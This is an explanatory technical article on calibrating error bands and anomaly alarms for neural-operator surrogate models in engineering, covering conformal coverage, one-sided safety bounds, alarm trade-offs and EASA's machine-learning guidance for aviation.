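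In a demonstration, NVIDIA trained a surrogate with a Gaussian-process head only on Fastback cars, then used it to predict the pressure on two other body styles. The surrogate's uncertainty on the Notchback, which is more similar to the Fastback, stayed near its level on Fastbacks. Uncertainty was highest on the extended roof and tailgate of the Estateback. The published figure doesn't show prediction errors, so we can't tell from it whether the predictions were also worst in those areas.

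The error band at each point then shows the engineer which regions to distrust, such as the wake behind the car. An interval on the drag also depends on how the errors at different points are correlated. Suppose drag were a plain average over 12,288 surface points, the number that NVIDIA samples per car in its training example. The standard deviation of the average would be about 111 times smaller than at a single point if the errors were independent, but no smaller if they were perfectly correlated. The engineer can avoid estimating this correlation by calibrating the interval directly on the drag errors of cars that a solver has already simulated.

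The results of these checks could lead to the following actions:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The input screen rejects the shape | A person checks the file before anyone runs the solver |
| The in-model check, pooled uncertainty or residual exceeds its threshold | Run the solver |
| No alarm, but the drag interval crosses the design limit | Run the solver |
| No alarm, and the whole interval is on the safe side of the limit | Accept the prediction and record it |
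| The solver does not converge | Call a person |

The coverage guarantee may not hold for the predictions that pass the checks. Suppose the drag interval has 95% coverage on familiar cars, and the checks send 20% of familiar cars to the solver. The interval misses for at most 5% of all familiar cars, but all of those misses could be among the 80% that the system accepts, so up to 6.25% of the accepted intervals could miss. Good checks should make the accepted predictions better than average, but this isn't guaranteed. If the engineer finalizes the checks first and then calibrates only on the calibration cars that pass them, the 95% coverage applies to the accepted predictions.

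### Calibrated bands for virtual sensors

Virtual sensing uses available readings to infer a quantity that nobody can measure directly. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators*, Kobayashi, Garg and colleagues (2025) calibrated error bands for three such tasks. Their method, the Conformalized Monte Carlo Operator, makes ten Monte Carlo dropout passes through a single DeepONet. Like Garg and Chakraborty's earlier method, it gives each location its own multiplier. The branch network is recurrent, so it can take a history of measurements as input.

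In the first task, the network receives the speed of a sliding lid over 90 time steps and predicts the turbulent energy at 4,225 points in the fluid below. In the second, it receives the history of how far a machine has stretched a metal specimen, and predicts the final stress throughout the specimen. The third starts from a week of readings at 12 neutron monitors and predicts the cosmic radiation dose rate at 65,341 places on Earth. The target was 95% coverage at each location:

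| Task | Calibration fields | Test fields | Average containment fraction | Lowest in any field | Fields below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 493 | 495 | 99.7% | 92.6% | 4 |
| Metal specimen | 2,384 | 100 | 99.0% | 53.3% | 4 |
| Radiation dose | 1,601 | 359 | 98.6% | 1.1% | 15 |

The averages are well above the target, probably because the published formula for the band includes the same unexplained factor of 1.96 as Garg and Chakraborty's. The bands therefore covered the worst fields poorly even though they were about twice as wide as the guarantee required.

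These failures matter more for safety than the averages do. In the worst metal specimen, the prediction was off by 28.5%, and the band was too narrow around the neck, where the stress was concentrated and where an engineer worried about the specimen breaking would look first. The researchers flag fields that combine a large error with poor coverage as critical outliers, but this test requires the true field, so a live system could not use it as an alarm.

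The data in the radiation task may have shifted over time, although the paper does not describe this as a shift. Each prediction uses seven days of readings, so the 365 days of 2023 would yield 359 predictions. The test set has 359 fields, and both published example days are in 2023. The sizes of the other two sets are also consistent with unbroken blocks of earlier days. If the data were split this way, the calibration period probably included the solar minimum of 2019, whereas the test year was close to a solar maximum. Solar activity affects how many cosmic rays reach Earth, so days from the two periods would not be exchangeable.

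On 10 May 2023, the band failed to contain the true dose rate at about 99% of locations. The prediction was off by only 1.9%, but the band had been calibrated on even smaller errors. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may work less well under atypical solar conditions. They did not test deliberately shifted inputs in any of the three tasks, and the descriptions of the flow and metal data suggest that those test inputs were familiar.

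There is less evidence from fusion and weather. Ma and colleagues cite both fields as motivation for calibrated bands but tested neither. Gopakumar and colleagues set a threshold for a tokamak, but it limits the residual, not the error in the magnetic field. Raonić and colleagues tested humidity forecasts in unfamiliar regions, but with an alarm rather than a calibrated band.

### The cost of rare anomalies

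Suppose a system handles 10,000 queries, of which 100 are anomalous. An alarm that detects 80% of anomalous inputs and has a 1% false-alarm rate flags 80 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs. Of the 179 flagged inputs, 45% are anomalous. If the system runs a solver on every flagged input, and each run takes ten hours, it would use 1,790 hours of computing, compared with 100,000 hours to solve all 10,000 cases.

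The system accepts the other 9,821 predictions, including the 20 anomalous ones that the alarm missed. This means 0.2% of accepted predictions are anomalous, compared with 1% without an alarm. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a bad prediction can cause. Twenty bad drag estimates may waste some time in an early design search, but the same number of bad dose estimates could injure people.

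The balance changes with the number of anomalies and the threshold of the alarm:

| Anomalous among 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Solver runs | Alarms that are right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 179 | 80 (45%) | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 108 | 8 (7%) | 2 |
| 100 | 95% | 10% | 1,085 | 95 (9%) | 5 |
| 100 | 87% | 15% | 1,572 | 87 (6%) | 13 |

The third row shows a hypothetical lower threshold, which takes 906 more solver runs than the first row to catch 15 more anomalies, or about 60 runs per additional anomaly. The last row uses the approximate rates from Raonić and colleagues' test of their alarm on waves. The alarm's false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test deliberately included many unfamiliar waves.

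When nine in ten alarms are false, a person who has to check them all may stop taking them seriously. So it is better to have the solver handle most alarms and a person handle only broken inputs and solver failures.

A second alarm helps only if it catches cases the first one misses. Suppose it has the same two rates as the alarm in the first row. If its mistakes are independent of the first alarm's, the number of missed cases falls from 20 to 4, and the number of solver runs rises to 293. If it fails on the same inputs, all 20 cases are still missed. NVIDIA argues that input screens, residuals and model uncertainty fail in different ways, which seems plausible, but its documentation includes no measurements of how often they fail on the same inputs.

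Random audits are a slow way to find the missed cases. If the user runs the solver on another 179 of the accepted predictions, chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one of the 20 missed cases is 31%. Raising it to 95% takes nearly 1,400 runs. Audits are better at detecting widespread errors than at finding a few isolated failures.

### When only one direction is dangerous

The usual error band treats errors in both directions as equally bad, but in many safety decisions only one direction is dangerous. For a turbine part that fails above 1,000 degrees, overestimating the peak temperature leads at worst to an unnecessary solver run or a rejected design, but if the surrogate underestimates it, someone may build a part that fails. The check should therefore bound the risk of classifying an unsafe part as safe.

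One-sided calibration does this by ranking signed errors instead of absolute ones. If u is the true peak temperature and û the predicted one, the score is

S = u − û

A positive score means that the prediction was too low. With q as the k-th smallest calibration score, and k equal to (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up as before, the ranking argument gives

P(u ≤ û + q) ≥ 1 − α

The system calls a part safe only if û + q is at most the limit L. An unsafe part that passes this test has u > L ≥ û + q, so its true temperature lies above the calibrated upper limit. It follows that

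P(unsafe and called safe) ≤ α

Suppose the nine calibration errors are −25, −18, −11, −7, −3, 4, 6, 9 and 14 degrees, and α = 0.2. The eighth smallest is 9, so the upper limit is û + 9. Ranking the absolute errors instead gives 18 as the eighth smallest, so the two-sided band is û ± 18. For a part with a predicted peak of 985 degrees, the one-sided limit is 994 and the system accepts the part. The two-sided band reaches 1,003, so the system would run the solver. The one-sided margin is never wider than the two-sided one, because a signed error is never larger than its absolute value.

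This bound is weak when unsafe parts are rare. If only 1% of parts are unsafe, a system that calls every part safe makes the dangerous error 1% of the time, which satisfies the bound for α = 0.05. A stronger requirement is to miss at most a fraction α of the unsafe parts. The method is the same as for limiting an alarm's missed failures. The user takes the predicted temperatures of n solved unsafe parts and calls a new part safe only if its predicted temperature is below the j-th smallest of them, where j is α(n + 1), rounded down.

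With α = 0.01, this requires at least 99 unsafe examples. If 1% of parts are unsafe, finding 99 of them by random sampling takes about 9,900 solver runs. Constructing unsafe parts is faster, but the guarantee then applies to parts like the constructed ones.

Both one-sided guarantees still assume exchangeability, and the usual relative error is a poor measure of the danger when that assumption fails. If the diffusivity of Jha's heated plate triples everywhere and the network keeps predicting the original temperatures, its predictions are 200% too high. If the diffusivity falls to a third, the true temperature triples and the same predictions are 67% too low. The underestimate has the smaller relative error, even though it is the one that could let a part overheat.

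### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses surrogates directly in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance that anticipates future requirements. EASA asks applicants to document the accuracy of the reference model, which for a surrogate is usually the solver, and to identify and mitigate the uncertainty the surrogate adds, since it is "another step away from reality". If the surrogate is less accurate than the physics-based model it replaces, something else has to compensate.

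Other objectives cover monitoring during operation. EASA calls the conditions in which a system's performance is guaranteed its operational design domain. The system should check that its inputs stay within this domain in range and distribution, and that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits. It should also indicate its confidence in each output, check that this confidence is high enough, and pass the monitoring results to be recorded.

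The methods for neural operators meet these objectives only in part:

| EASA objective | What the methods can provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicate confidence in the output | An error band with known average coverage on familiar inputs | Coverage for an individual input or after a shift |
| Monitor the range and distribution of inputs | Range checks, and alarms with a known false-alarm rate | A guaranteed detection rate for new kinds of input |
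| Monitor the performance of outputs | Residuals, and solver runs on a random sample | The actual error of each accepted prediction |
| Mitigate the surrogate's additional uncertainty | A bound on the gap between surrogate and solver | The gap between solver and reality |

A mismatch between the design domain and the calibration set is easy to overlook. The domain might cover air speeds from 20 to 60 metres per second, while nearly all the calibration cases lie between 30 and 40. A band with 90% coverage on average could fail on most cases at 60, even though 60 is inside the domain. Valentin's proposed certification tests include checking calibration separately in subgroups of the data, which would expose the problem if each subgroup has enough solved cases.

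EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. The monitoring objectives in the second issue leave the choice of method to the applicant and set no numerical detection rate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a process for meeting EASA's objectives, with collision avoidance as the worked example. Developers first describe how people will use the system, then derive its design domain from that description.

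In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence needed for a tool should depend on how much people rely on it. A tool may not need qualification (formal approval of the tool itself) if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If nobody verifies the outputs in this way and safety depends on them, EASA expects qualification, and a higher risk calls for a stricter level of it. An engineer who searches thousands of designs with a surrogate and then confirms the chosen one with a trusted solver would have a good case for skipping qualification. The layered system above would not, because it runs the solver on only 179 of 10,000 queries and relies on the surrogate for the rest.

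The same paper warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It encourages authorities to ask how applicants will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

To measure how reliably the alarm detects anomalies, an applicant would have to test it on solved anomalous cases. If the alarm catches all of 29 independent cases of one kind, the applicant can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of that kind. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 cases with no misses. Each kind of anomaly needs its own cases, so the test can't cover kinds that nobody has thought of.
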